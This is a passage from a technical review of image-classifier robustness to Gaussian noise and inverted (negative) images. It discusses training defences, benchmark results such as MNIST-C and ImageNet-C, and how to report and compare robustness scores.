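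Stracke and colleagues tested the method on segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel of a street scene. Networks trained on ordinary street scenes did better at night with the preprocessing than without it. They still did well when the program set up to 70% of the values in z to zero, starting with the smallest. Passing on |z| instead of z would make the input insensitive to inversion, but it would also hide which side of each edge is lighter. Recent defences tested on both noise and inversion are hard to find, although the inversion test would take only one extra pass over the test images.

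### Fine-tuning on negatives

The most direct defence is to train on negatives. Hosseini and colleagues retrained networks on negatives alone after first training them on ordinary MNIST digits and road signs. Accuracy on negatives rose as they used more of them, but accuracy on unaltered images fell because the new training set contained no ordinary images.

They also trained networks from scratch only on negatives, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed low even with many training images. A network trained on dark digits against a light background thus has trouble with light digits against a dark one. Convolutional networks do badly on whichever polarity is missing from their training, so negatives are not inherently hard for them.

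Fine-tuning gave higher accuracy on negatives than training from scratch with the same number of negatives, so the networks could reuse some of what they had learned from ordinary images. This advantage shrank as the number of negatives grew.

### Mixing both polarities

Keeping the ordinary images in the training set avoids the loss on them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data*, trained a LeNet on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with both the ordinary images and their negatives. For some networks they added a consistency penalty to the loss,

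λ‖s(x) − s(1 − x)‖²,

where s(x) is the list of class scores before the softmax and λ sets the strength of the penalty. It pushes the network to give an image and its negative the same scores, which is a stricter demand than giving them the same label.

The last column of the table covers ordinary images and negatives squeezed into the top half or top quarter of the brightness range, which makes them pale and faint. None of the networks had trained on these images.

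| Dataset | Training | Ordinary images | Negatives | Pale, faint images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary images only | 99.2% | – | 29.9% |
| MNIST | With negatives | 99.2% | 99.2% | 60.4% |
| MNIST | With negatives and penalty | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary images only | 70.1% | – | 26.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | With negatives | 74.5% | 72.4% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | With negatives and penalty | 77.4% | 77.0% | 55.3% |

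Adding negatives to the training set brought accuracy on negatives to within about 2 points of accuracy on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on ordinary images also rose by 4 points. That gain may not carry over to a normal training setup, because Wang and colleagues had switched off batch normalisation and the usual augmentation, such as random flips, so any additional variety in the training images might have helped.

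The networks learned to ignore only some changes in brightness. The MNIST network that had trained on negatives was almost always right on both polarities, but it misclassified about 40% of the pale images, whose pixel values were squeezed into the top of the range. It did not have this problem with darkened images, whose pixel values were a half or a quarter of the original. Halving every pixel value also halves every filter response, so the pattern of responses stays much the same. Making an image pale also adds a constant to every pixel, which changes the pattern for any filter whose weights don't add up to zero.

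The benefit of the penalty is less certain than the benefit of the negatives. Wang and colleagues tried nine values of λ and reported the best, an advantage that the networks without a penalty did not have. They also measured how often a network classified all six versions of a digit correctly (both polarities, each at full, half and quarter brightness), but their results vary between tables. For the MNIST network trained with negatives, one table gives 95.4% and another gives 98.4%.

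Wang and colleagues also tried a form of adversarial training on whichever of the six versions gave the highest loss. This was unstable on MNIST, where accuracy on ordinary digits dropped to 84.0% in one table and 53.6% in another. Accuracy recovered to 99.4% with the consistency penalty.

Training with negatives also slightly improved accuracy on drawings. An ImageNet network trained on photographs alone recognised 12.0% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketches in the same 1,000 classes. Adding negatives raised this to 13.6%.

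### What does inversion cost as an augmentation?

Training on both polarities can lower accuracy on ordinary images in a small enough network. In *On the Generalization Effects of Linear Transformations in Data Augmentation*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 100 units on MNIST, adding one kind of altered image at a time. They repeated each experiment with nine random seeds.

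| Added to the training images | Accuracy on ordinary digits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.08% |
| Inverted digits | 97.29% |
| Vertically flipped digits | 97.30% |
| Horizontally flipped digits | 97.37% |
| Rotated digits | 98.65% |

Inversion had the worst effect of the 20 alterations tested, increasing the number of errors by about 40%. Flips do harm because a mirrored 2 is not a normal digit, but an inverted 2 is still a 2, so wrong labels can't explain the result. A more likely cause is that a small network has to use part of its limited capacity to learn the second polarity.

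The nine networks also disagreed more after training with inverted digits. The share of predictions that differed from the majority vote rose from 0.95% to 1.82%. Wang and colleagues saw no such drawback with LeNet, perhaps because convolutional layers handle edges more efficiently, but the two studies also differed in other ways. Wu and colleagues did not test accuracy on negatives, so they measured the harm from the defence but not its benefit.

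### When is polarity worth keeping?

An automated search can also indicate whether inversion is useful. *AutoAugment* (2018) describes a program that tries many combinations of image alterations and keeps those that give the best accuracy on ordinary validation images. Inversion was among the alterations it chose most often for SVHN, a dataset of street photographs of house numbers, but it almost never chose inversion for CIFAR-10. The paper's explanation is that the exact colour of a house number matters less than its colour relative to the background.

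*Learning Optimal Data Augmentation Policies via Bayesian Optimization for Image Classification Tasks* (2019) ran a separate search with a different method and reached a similar result for the house-number dataset SVHN. The combinations it selected repeatedly include inversion, often with a probability above 0.6.

House numbers are painted both light on dark and dark on light, so an inverted one still looks like a plausible house number, whereas an inverted photograph of a ship does not look like an ordinary photograph. Neither search measured accuracy on inverted images, so CIFAR-10 training may omit inversion because it does not improve accuracy on ordinary images, even though it would help a great deal on inverted ones.

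A classifier that ignores polarity completely must give an image x and its negative 1 − x the same label, so it makes mistakes when the negative of one class resembles another class, as with white wolves and timber wolves, or greyscale prohibition and mandatory signs. Polarity can also be useful evidence when no two classes are negatives of each other. For example, a light area at the top of a photograph is often sky. Le and Kayal's edge units, which discard both polarity and absolute colour, lost accuracy on ordinary images.

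Separate pathways avoid this problem by keeping the two polarities apart. On the 100 ImageNet classes, the on-off design raised the accuracy of a seven-layer convolutional network from 40.8% to 44.4%. But a network that can still tell the polarities apart can learn to depend on the difference, so this version may be less reliable on negatives than the MNIST version.

Correcting the image is sometimes better than changing the classifier, as with the polarity tag on X-rays, because it preserves the meaning of light and dark. A simpler rule would work for MNIST, where ordinary images are mostly black. Inverting any image whose mean brightness is above 0.5 would restore nearly every negative and leave nearly every ordinary digit alone, with no retraining. The rule would fail on CIFAR-10, where the average pixel is close to mid-grey, because it would invert many ordinary photographs.

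A high score on inverted MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a defence would work on photographs, since a single threshold could achieve it.

### Do noise defences help with a partial inversion?

MNIST-C, a benchmark by Mu and Gilmer, allows a rough test of whether robustness to noise carries over to inversion. Its stripe corruption inverts only a central band of each digit. The benchmark has no Gaussian noise, but it includes shot noise and impulse noise.

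Mu and Gilmer tested a plain convolutional network and five models from research on adversarial attacks. Three of the five are adversarially trained convolutional networks. One of these, by Madry and colleagues, was trained on images altered by projected gradient descent (PGD). The other two share a different architecture, and one of them was trained on images altered by a second network, a generative adversarial network (GAN). The fourth model is a capsule network, which groups its units into small vectors that represent parts of an object. The fifth, ABS, by Schott and colleagues, learns a separate model of what each digit looks like and picks the digit whose model best accounts for the image.

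| Model | Clean | Shot noise | Impulse noise | Stripe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 99.22% | 98.26% | 95.20% | 91.47% |
| Madry and colleagues' network (PGD) | 98.40% | 98.05% | 57.47% | 62.54% |
| Second architecture (PGD) | 98.45% | 98.16% | 55.72% | 80.20% |
| Second architecture (GAN) | 98.93% | 98.38% | 50.26% | 76.31% |
| Capsule network | 99.39% | 98.27% | 85.45% | 30.30% |
| ABS | 98.99% | 97.34% | 97.10% | 24.39% |

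Shot noise was too mild to separate the models. Under impulse noise, ABS was the most accurate of the six, 1.9 points ahead of the plain network, but on stripes it was the least accurate, 67 points behind the plain network. Among the five defended models, the ranking on stripes is almost the reverse of the ranking under impulse noise. These results show that a model that tolerates noise may not tolerate even a partial inversion, but five models, three of them closely related, are too few to establish that the two abilities conflict.

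Mu and Gilmer connect the poor results of adversarial training on MNIST to the thresholding found in Madry and colleagues' network. Both impulse noise and the stripe can turn a black pixel white, which takes it across any threshold. The capsule network and ABS must have failed on the stripe for some other reason, since they handled impulse noise much better. ABS also scored 98.08% when the whole image was brighter, so a lighter background alone does not make it fail. Perhaps a model of digits treats scattered wrong pixels as random error but a solid white band as part of the object.

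None of the five is primarily a noise defence, and the benchmark results include no network trained only with Gaussian augmentation. There is little reason to expect such training to help under inversion, because adding noise to a light digit on a dark background still leaves the digit lighter than the background.

### Training on every corruption except one

Mu and Gilmer also fine-tuned the plain network on corrupted digits. In one experiment they used 30 of their 31 corruptions and tested the network on the one left out.

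| Training | Shot noise | Impulse noise | Stripe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean digits only | 98.26% | 95.20% | 91.47% |
| All corruptions except the one tested | 98.06% | 95.79% | 75.36% |
| All 31 corruptions | 97.86% | 97.56% | 98.21% |
| Only the corruption tested | 99.14% | 98.72% | 99.28% |

When the stripe was left out of the training set, accuracy on stripes fell by 16 points and the error rate almost tripled, even though the set still contained full inversion and several kinds of noise. Training on fully inverted digits was evidently not enough to classify digits with an inverted band.

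The network may have learned to infer the polarity of the whole image from its background and classify the digit accordingly. A striped image has a dark background at the sides and a light one in the middle, so this rule would give conflicting results. Mu and Gilmer did not test this, and the other 29 corruptions may have contributed to the loss of accuracy. Isolating the effect of inversion would require training a network only on ordinary digits and full negatives.

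Mu and Gilmer's tables give no score for full inversion, although their code can produce it. The stripe score is a poor substitute because their plain network lost only 8 points on stripes, while plain networks in other studies lost 65 or more on full MNIST negatives. The outer parts of a striped digit keep their usual polarity and may be enough to identify it.

A model can also pass either test and fail the other. The mean-brightness rule would correct a full negative but leave the stripe in place on an image that was still mostly dark. An unsigned edge filter gives the same output for a digit and its negative, but responds strongly to the two long edges of the stripe. Conversely, a network that relied only on the outer parts of a digit could be unaffected by the stripe and still fail when the whole image was inverted. The stripe tests whether a model can handle a local reversal and the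 false edges that come with it, so full inversion has to be measured separately.

One network can still tolerate both noise and inverted stripes. After training on all 31 corruptions, the plain network scored between 97% and 99% on shot noise, impulse noise and stripes, and its accuracy on clean digits fell only from 99.22% to 99.06%. However, it had to be trained on each kind of change, and MNIST is an easy dataset. The experiment does not show whether a network for large photographs could learn both with so small a loss of accuracy on clean images.

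## How should results be reported and compared across defences?

A report on a defence should give accuracy on clean images, at each noise level tested and on negatives as separate results, and describe exactly how the images were altered. A single score can rank the wrong defence first, because it depends on the noise levels included and the baseline used for comparison. Small details of the test can matter more than the defence itself. One network scored 57% under severe noise when the researchers added the noise themselves, but only 10% on a benchmark's stored images with noise of the same strength.

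### Scores taken from the noise curve

Let A(σ) be a model's accuracy on test images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, so that A(0) is its clean accuracy. The simplest score is A(σ) at one chosen σ, but it doesn't measure accuracy at other noise levels or show how the errors are spread over the images. An accuracy of 99% could mean that the model fails on every noisy copy of 1% of the images, or on 1% of the noisy copies of each image.

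A stricter score separates these cases by counting an image only if the model correctly classifies all of, say, 100 noisy copies of it. A model that always fails on the same 1% of images still scores 99%, while one that has a 1% chance of failing on each copy of every image scores about 37%. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of guidelines for testing defences against attackers, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend scoring each image this way when a test combines several attacks.

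The area under the noise curve combines many noise levels. Dividing it by the width of the tested range gives the average height of the curve,

Ā = (1/σₘₐₓ) ∫ A(σ) dσ, with σ running from 0 to σₘₐₓ.

In practice, the experimenter measures accuracy at several values of σ, joins the points with straight lines, and computes the area underneath. This area depends heavily on σₘₐₓ, the largest σ included. Averaging accuracy over a benchmark's five severity levels gives a similar score, but ImageNet-C's weaker levels are closer together in σ, so the average gives weak noise more weight than the area does.

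Another option is to report the σ at which accuracy falls to a chosen threshold, such as 50%, which shows how much noise the model can tolerate. The threshold has to lie above chance and below the clean accuracy of every model in the comparison. This single value of σ does not describe the rest of the accuracy curve.

Rusak and colleagues measured tolerance image by image, scaling up one draw of noise until the network made a mistake. In symbols, their score is

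ε* = median of ‖δₘᵢₙ‖ over the test images,

where δₘᵢₙ is the scaled noise at the first mistake. An image that the network already gets wrong has a distance of 0, and one that never causes a mistake has an infinite distance. For the undefended ResNet-50, ε* corresponds to a σ of about 0.10. Half of the images have not yet caused a mistake at that strength, so accuracy there should be at least about 50%.

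The median does not measure how fragile the most fragile images are. If the smallest 40% of distances were halved, ε* would not change.

### Two defences whose curves cross

The following invented accuracies are for two defences tested on ten equally common classes:

| | σ = 0 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 95% | 90% | 62% | 30% | 14% |
| Defence B | 86% | 82% | 70% | 48% | 26% |

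The curves cross at σ = 0.15, where both defences score 76%. The choice of score therefore decides which defence wins:

| Score | Defence A | Defence B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at σ = 0.1 | 90% | 82% | A |
| Accuracy at σ = 0.2 | 62% | 70% | B |
| Average height, σ from 0 to 0.2 | 84.3% | 80.0% | A |
| Average height, σ from 0 to 0.4 | 59.1% | 64.0% | B |
| σ at which accuracy falls to 80% | 0.14 | 0.12 | A |
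| σ at which accuracy falls to 50% | 0.24 | 0.29 | B |
| Points lost between σ = 0 and σ = 0.1 | 5 | 4 | B |

B looks better in the last row, although A is 8 points more accurate at that noise level. B's accuracy falls less partly because it started lower.

Real curves also cross, as those of VGG16-BN and GoogLeNet did on Tamil characters. An author who picks σ after seeing the results can usually find a value that favours the new defence, so the range should be fixed beforehand.

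A user who knows how often noise occurs can choose between the defences by weighting their accuracies accordingly. If a share p of the images has noise with σ = 0.3 and the rest are clean, Defence A scores 95(1 − p) + 30p and Defence B scores 86(1 − p) + 48p. B is better only if p is more than one third, even though it is 18 points ahead on the noisy images. Hendrycks and Dietterich similarly define robustness to corruptions as accuracy averaged over corruptions according to how often they occur in the real world. Their benchmark approximates those frequencies by giving its 15 corruptions equal weight.

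### Prediction stability

Some researchers ask whether noise changes a model's answer, without asking whether the answer was right. Prediction stability is the share of noisy copies that get the same label as the clean image:

S(σ) = P( f(x + δ) = f(x) ).

Ge, Chau and colleagues (2020) tested nine training methods on noisy images in *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*. Their own defence, random spiking, replaces the outputs of some randomly chosen units with random values during training. They made 20 noisy copies of each of 1,000 test images and scaled the noise so that, before clipping, every copy was the same distance from its original.

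On CIFAR-10, at a distance of 2.5 (σ of about 0.045), random spiking combined with adversarial training had a stability of 87.9%, while the methods without random spiking had 70% or less. Stability measures how often predictions stay the same under noise, not how often they are correct. The combined method misclassified 6.2% of clean images, and noise can turn a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse, so its accuracy under noise could have been anywhere from about 82% to 94%.

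A model that labels every image "ship" is perfectly stable, because its answer never changes, but it is useless. A defence can also score low on stability because it rejects inputs that look unlike its training data. MagNet, one of the defences in the comparison, rejected most of the noisy MNIST digits once the noise moved them a distance of more than 1 (σ of about 0.04), so its stability was close to 0. Most of the other methods stayed above 99% even at a distance of 5.

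Hendrycks and Dietterich report the flip probability for ImageNet-P, a companion benchmark with sequences of slightly altered images. In its noise sequences, this is 1 − S, the share of noisy images that the classifier labels differently from the clean image. They found that adding batch normalisation to the network VGG-19 improved its accuracy on the corruptions in ImageNet-C but made its answers less stable on ImageNet-P.

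### Corruption error and relative corruption error

The usual summary score for ImageNet-C is the mean corruption error (mCE), which compares a model with AlexNet. Let E(s, c) be the model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and B(s, c) the error rate of AlexNet. Then

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ B(s, c),

where s runs from 1 to 5. The mCE is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions, usually multiplied by 100. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

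Dividing a model's error by AlexNet's stops hard corruptions from dominating the average, but it hides how accurate the model is. ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 80 for Gaussian noise, which means it makes 80% as many errors as AlexNet. Its accuracy under that noise is only about 29%.

Relative mCE measures how much accuracy the model loses, instead of how many errors it makes:

relative CE(c) = Σₛ (E(s, c) − E₀) / Σₛ (B(s, c) − B₀),

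where E₀ and B₀ are the two error rates on clean images. ResNet-50 beats AlexNet on mCE, 76.7 to 100, but does worse on relative mCE, 105.0 to 100. The reason is its better starting point. Rusak and colleagues measured average accuracies of 39.2% for ResNet-50 and 21.1% for AlexNet on ImageNet-C. With clean accuracies of 76.1% and 56.5%, the two networks lost about 37 and 35 points. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the newer designs had become more accurate without becoming much more robust.

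A user who needs correct labels would still choose ResNet-50. Relative mCE helps show where errors come from, but papers should never report it alone, because a model that gives every image the same label loses no accuracy under corruption and gets a perfect score of 0.

Defences with similar scores on either average can also have opposite strengths. On CIFAR-10-C, Ford and colleagues found a mean accuracy of 80.9% for adversarial training and 81.2% for Gaussian augmentation with σ up to 0.1. The network trained on Gaussian noise was 9 points more accurate than the adversarially trained one under shot noise, but 18 points less accurate under low contrast.

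### A reversed ranking on MNIST-C

Mu and Gilmer reported both mean accuracy and relative mCE for six models on MNIST-C, with the plain network as the baseline:

| Model | Mean accuracy | Relative mCE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 91.21% | 100 |
| ABS | 82.46% | 234 |
| Second architecture (GAN) | 81.14% | 497 |
| Madry and colleagues' network (PGD) | 80.06% | 449 |
| Second architecture (PGD) | 78.86% | 579 |
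| Capsule network | 77.60% | 531 |

The GAN-trained network has higher average accuracy than Madry and colleagues' network but a worse relative mCE. The last two models in the table also rank in opposite orders on the two measures.

Brightness alone accounts for the reversal between the GAN-trained network and Madry and colleagues' network. When the digits became brighter, the plain network lost 1.9 points. Madry and colleagues' network lost 53.8 points, or 28 times as many, and the GAN-trained network lost 67.9, or 36 times as many. Each ratio makes up nearly half of that model's total. Without brightness, the two models are almost level, with the GAN-trained network slightly ahead.

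Dividing a defence's accuracy loss by a baseline's gives the most weight to the corruptions on which the baseline loses least. The plain network lost 43 points on digits shifted off centre, about 23 times its loss on brightness. A point lost on brightness therefore counts that much more than a point lost on shifted digits, though there is no reason to think it matters that much more to a user.

Even plain averages need a note on what they include. Mu and Gilmer's means match their results for the individual corruptions only if the clean test set counts as a sixteenth entry. Without it, the GAN-trained network averages 79.95% and Madry and colleagues' network averages 78.84%. The order stays the same, but comparing a 15-corruption average with the published figures would introduce an error of about one percentage point.

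### What makes two results incomparable?

The same reported noise level can mean different strengths of noise, depending on the pixel scale, whether the number is a variance or a standard deviation, whether the noise is added before or after standardisation, and whether the program clips the result. Reading a standard deviation of 0.05 as a variance, for example, makes the noise more than four times as strong.

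Truncating the noise is a less obvious choice. Luo and colleagues limited each noise value to between −2σ and 2σ before adding it, which lowers the standard deviation by only about 4% but removes the rare large values. At σ = 0.2, truncated noise could not push any pure black or white MNIST pixel past 0.5, whereas ordinary Gaussian noise would push about five per digit past it.

Luo and colleagues scored only the images that every tested network classified correctly without noise. This hides differences in clean accuracy and makes each model's score depend on which other models are in the comparison, since adding a weak model removes more of the hard images from the shared test set.

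Unequal clean accuracy is harder to deal with, because a defence often trades clean accuracy against accuracy under noise. Ge and colleagues advise adjusting each defence until clean accuracies are similar, and their nine methods had clean error rates between 4.3% and 6.2% on CIFAR-10. Where this is impossible, an author can test each defence at several settings and plot accuracy under noise against clean accuracy. One defence is clearly better than another if it has higher accuracy under noise at every level of clean accuracy.

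### Training on the test corruption

A model usually handles a corruption it has trained on much better than corruptions it hasn't seen. When Mu and Gilmer fine-tuned on 30 corruptions and tested on the one left out, average accuracy rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%. When they included the tested corruption in training, it rose to 98.0%.

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the corruptions in ImageNet-C and ask researchers who do so to disclose it. They allow training on other distortions, including uniform noise, and supply four extra corruptions, including speckle noise, for choosing settings. It is hard to separate these permitted distortions from the test corruptions, since uniform noise and speckle noise are both closely related to Gaussian noise.

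Rusak and colleagues put a model's score in brackets if it had trained on one of the tested corruptions. They also gave a second average without the noise corruptions, and the ranking changed:

| Training | All 15 corruptions | 12 corruptions other than noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | (49.4%) | 47.1% |
| AugMix | 48.3% | 50.4% |
| Learned noise, neighbouring pixels related | 50.4% | 47.0% |

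AugMix trains on blends of several altered copies of each image. It comes second to Gaussian training on the full benchmark but is 3.3 points ahead when the noise corruptions are left out.

Rusak and colleagues left the learned noise in the last row without brackets, arguing that it differs enough from the benchmark's noise. Readers might disagree, since a network trained on the learned noise also does far better under noise than under other corruptions. Rusak and colleagues point out a similar overlap in AugMix, which trains on images with fewer brightness levels, and these images resemble the benchmark's JPEG corruption.

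Training on Gaussian noise is reasonable if the system will encounter it in use. The score then measures how well the network learned a known condition, but is weak evidence of how it would handle an unknown one.

### Fresh noise and stored noise

The 57% and 10% in this section's opening are accuracies at severity 5 of ImageNet-C for an Inception v3 network that Ford and colleagues had trained with Gaussian noise. The network scored 57% when they added noise to each image in memory and passed it straight to the network, and 10% when they used the public JPEG files. People can hardly see the JPEG compression, but in one example the network's answer changed from "space shuttle" with 99% confidence to "submarine" with 52%.

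| Test | Ordinary network, fresh | Noise-trained network, fresh | Ordinary network, stored | Noise-trained network, stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, mean of five levels | 40.3% | 67.5% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Mildest contrast loss | 68.2% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 63.9% |
| Mildest fog | 67.3% | 65.1% | 61.3% | 62.9% |

Storing the images in compressed form reduced the benefit of noise training from 27 points to 4. Under mild fog and mild contrast loss, it also changed which network was better. A likely cause is that compression makes the noise in neighbouring pixels correlated, while the network had trained only on noise that was independent from pixel to pixel.

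Not every noise-trained network is this fragile. Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-50, trained at σ = 0.5, averaged 58% on the stored Gaussian images. They used the JPEG files because the benchmark's creators recommend them for reproducibility, which is a good reason when comparing with published ImageNet-C results. An experimenter who wants to measure the effect of Gaussian noise alone should add it in memory. CIFAR-10-C avoids the problem because its files store uncompressed pixel values.

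### Checks on a noise curve

Carlini and colleagues advise authors who claim that a defence improves robustness in general to test it with Gaussian noise of increasing standard deviation, and not to train on that noise. They also recommend plotting accuracy against the size of the change, and call such plots among the most useful diagnostics. Most of their advice is about attacks, but several of their checks work for noise as well:

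1. Report clean accuracy next to every other result. A defence that lowers it a lot may not be worth having if noise is rare.
2. Extend the curve until accuracy reaches chance. ConvNeXt was still at about 95% or higher under the strongest noise in the Tamil benchmark, so that test did not find its limit.
3. Be suspicious if accuracy levels off well above chance. The noise may be weaker than intended, for example because a later step rescales it.
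4. Release the code and the trained model, so that others can test noise levels that the author left out.

One of the checks that Carlini and colleagues recommend is too strict for random noise. An attacker who may change an image more should succeed at least as often, so accuracy that rises with the size of the allowed change points to a faulty attack. Random noise, however, can raise accuracy slightly, as the mildest noise in VLM-RobustBench did on average. Carlini and colleagues also warn against following their list mindlessly, since a useless defence could pass every check.

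Papers from 2026 report noise results differently. The Tamil benchmark gives a mean accuracy, Levene and Harris give a ratio of errors, and SwordBench covers a different range of noise from Cohen and Gilmore. Each choice suits its own study, but readers can't convert one result into another without the underlying accuracies. Publishing accuracy at every σ, even in an appendix, would solve most of this problem.

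### Inversion on its own line

Averaging inversion with other corruptions would hide most of the accuracy lost to it. If a benchmark with 15 corruptions added inversion, a 60-point loss on negatives would lower the overall average by less than 4 points. Averaging inversion with noise alone would still hide how a model's accuracy differs between the two. A model that scores 90% under noise and 20% on negatives has the same mean as one that scores 55% on both, although the two models need very different repairs.

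Papers should also report the chance level with accuracy on negatives, so that readers can calculate what share of its above-chance accuracy the model keeps. A model with poor clean accuracy can still keep a large share, so papers should report the share together with accuracy on both clean images and negatives.

The share can also be negative, as it was for the linear classifier that got none of the inverted MNIST digits right. A score below chance means that the model's predictions still depend on the image but are wrong more often than random guesses would be. If a two-class model scores 0% on negatives, swapping its two labels would raise the score to 100%.

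Authors should say how they calculated the chance level if some classes are more common than others. They should also state whether they inverted the whole image, only part of it or only its colours, and whether anyone checked that the labels still fit the inverted images.

### Noise draws and training runs

Repeating a noise test with new random values shows how much the score depends on those values. For one trained model and N test images, the standard deviation between draws is at most

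√(A(1 − A)/N),

which is 0.4 points for 10,000 images and an accuracy of 80%. Averaging 20 draws reduces this to 0.09 points.

Retraining the network shows how much the score depends on random factors in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the images. This variation can be far larger than the variation between noise draws. In the experiment with on-centre and off-centre filters, the plain network's accuracy on inverted digits had a standard deviation of about 10 points over six training runs, which repeated noise draws on a single network would not have revealed.

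Ge and colleagues measured both kinds of variation by training 16 networks for each method and testing each network with 20 noise draws per image. The networks trained with random spiking differed little from one another in stability, which is useful to know when planning to train only one.

If s₁ is the standard deviation between training runs and s₂ the one between noise draws, the average over k runs with r draws each has a standard deviation of

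√((s₁² + s₂²/r)/k).

Suppose the standard deviation is 1 point between training runs (s₁) and 0.4 points between noise draws (s₂). One network with 20 draws gives an uncertainty of 1.0 point, while five networks with one draw each give 0.48. Here, extra training runs reduce the uncertainty more than extra draws do, but they take much more compute. An unexplained "±" could refer to either kind of variation.

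### A model results table

The invented results below continue the example of defences A and B. The test set has 10,000 photographs in ten equally common classes, so chance accuracy is 10%. The program adds Gaussian noise to each image on the 0 to 1 scale, clips the result, standardises it and passes it to the network without saving it. Each accuracy is the mean of five training runs with three noise draws each, and "±" is the standard deviation between training runs. Brackets mark noise strengths used in that model's training.

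| | Undefended | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in training | None | σ up to 0.1 | σ up to 0.4 |
| Negatives in training | None | None | None |
| Clean accuracy | 96 ± 0.2% | 95 ± 0.2% | 86 ± 0.4% |
| Accuracy at σ = 0.1 | 70 ± 1.5% | (90 ± 0.4%) | (82 ± 0.5%) |
| Accuracy at σ = 0.2 | 30 ± 2.0% | 62 ± 1.0% | (70 ± 0.6%) |
| Accuracy at σ = 0.3 | 15 ± 1.2% | 30 ± 1.3% | (48 ± 0.9%) |
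| Accuracy at σ = 0.4 | 11 ± 0.5% | 14 ± 0.8% | (26 ± 1.0%) |
| σ at which accuracy falls to 50% | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Largest standard deviation between noise draws | 0.3 points | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Accuracy on full negatives | 38 ± 4% | 37 ± 4% | 33 ± 5% |
| Above-chance accuracy kept on negatives | 33% | 32% | 30% |
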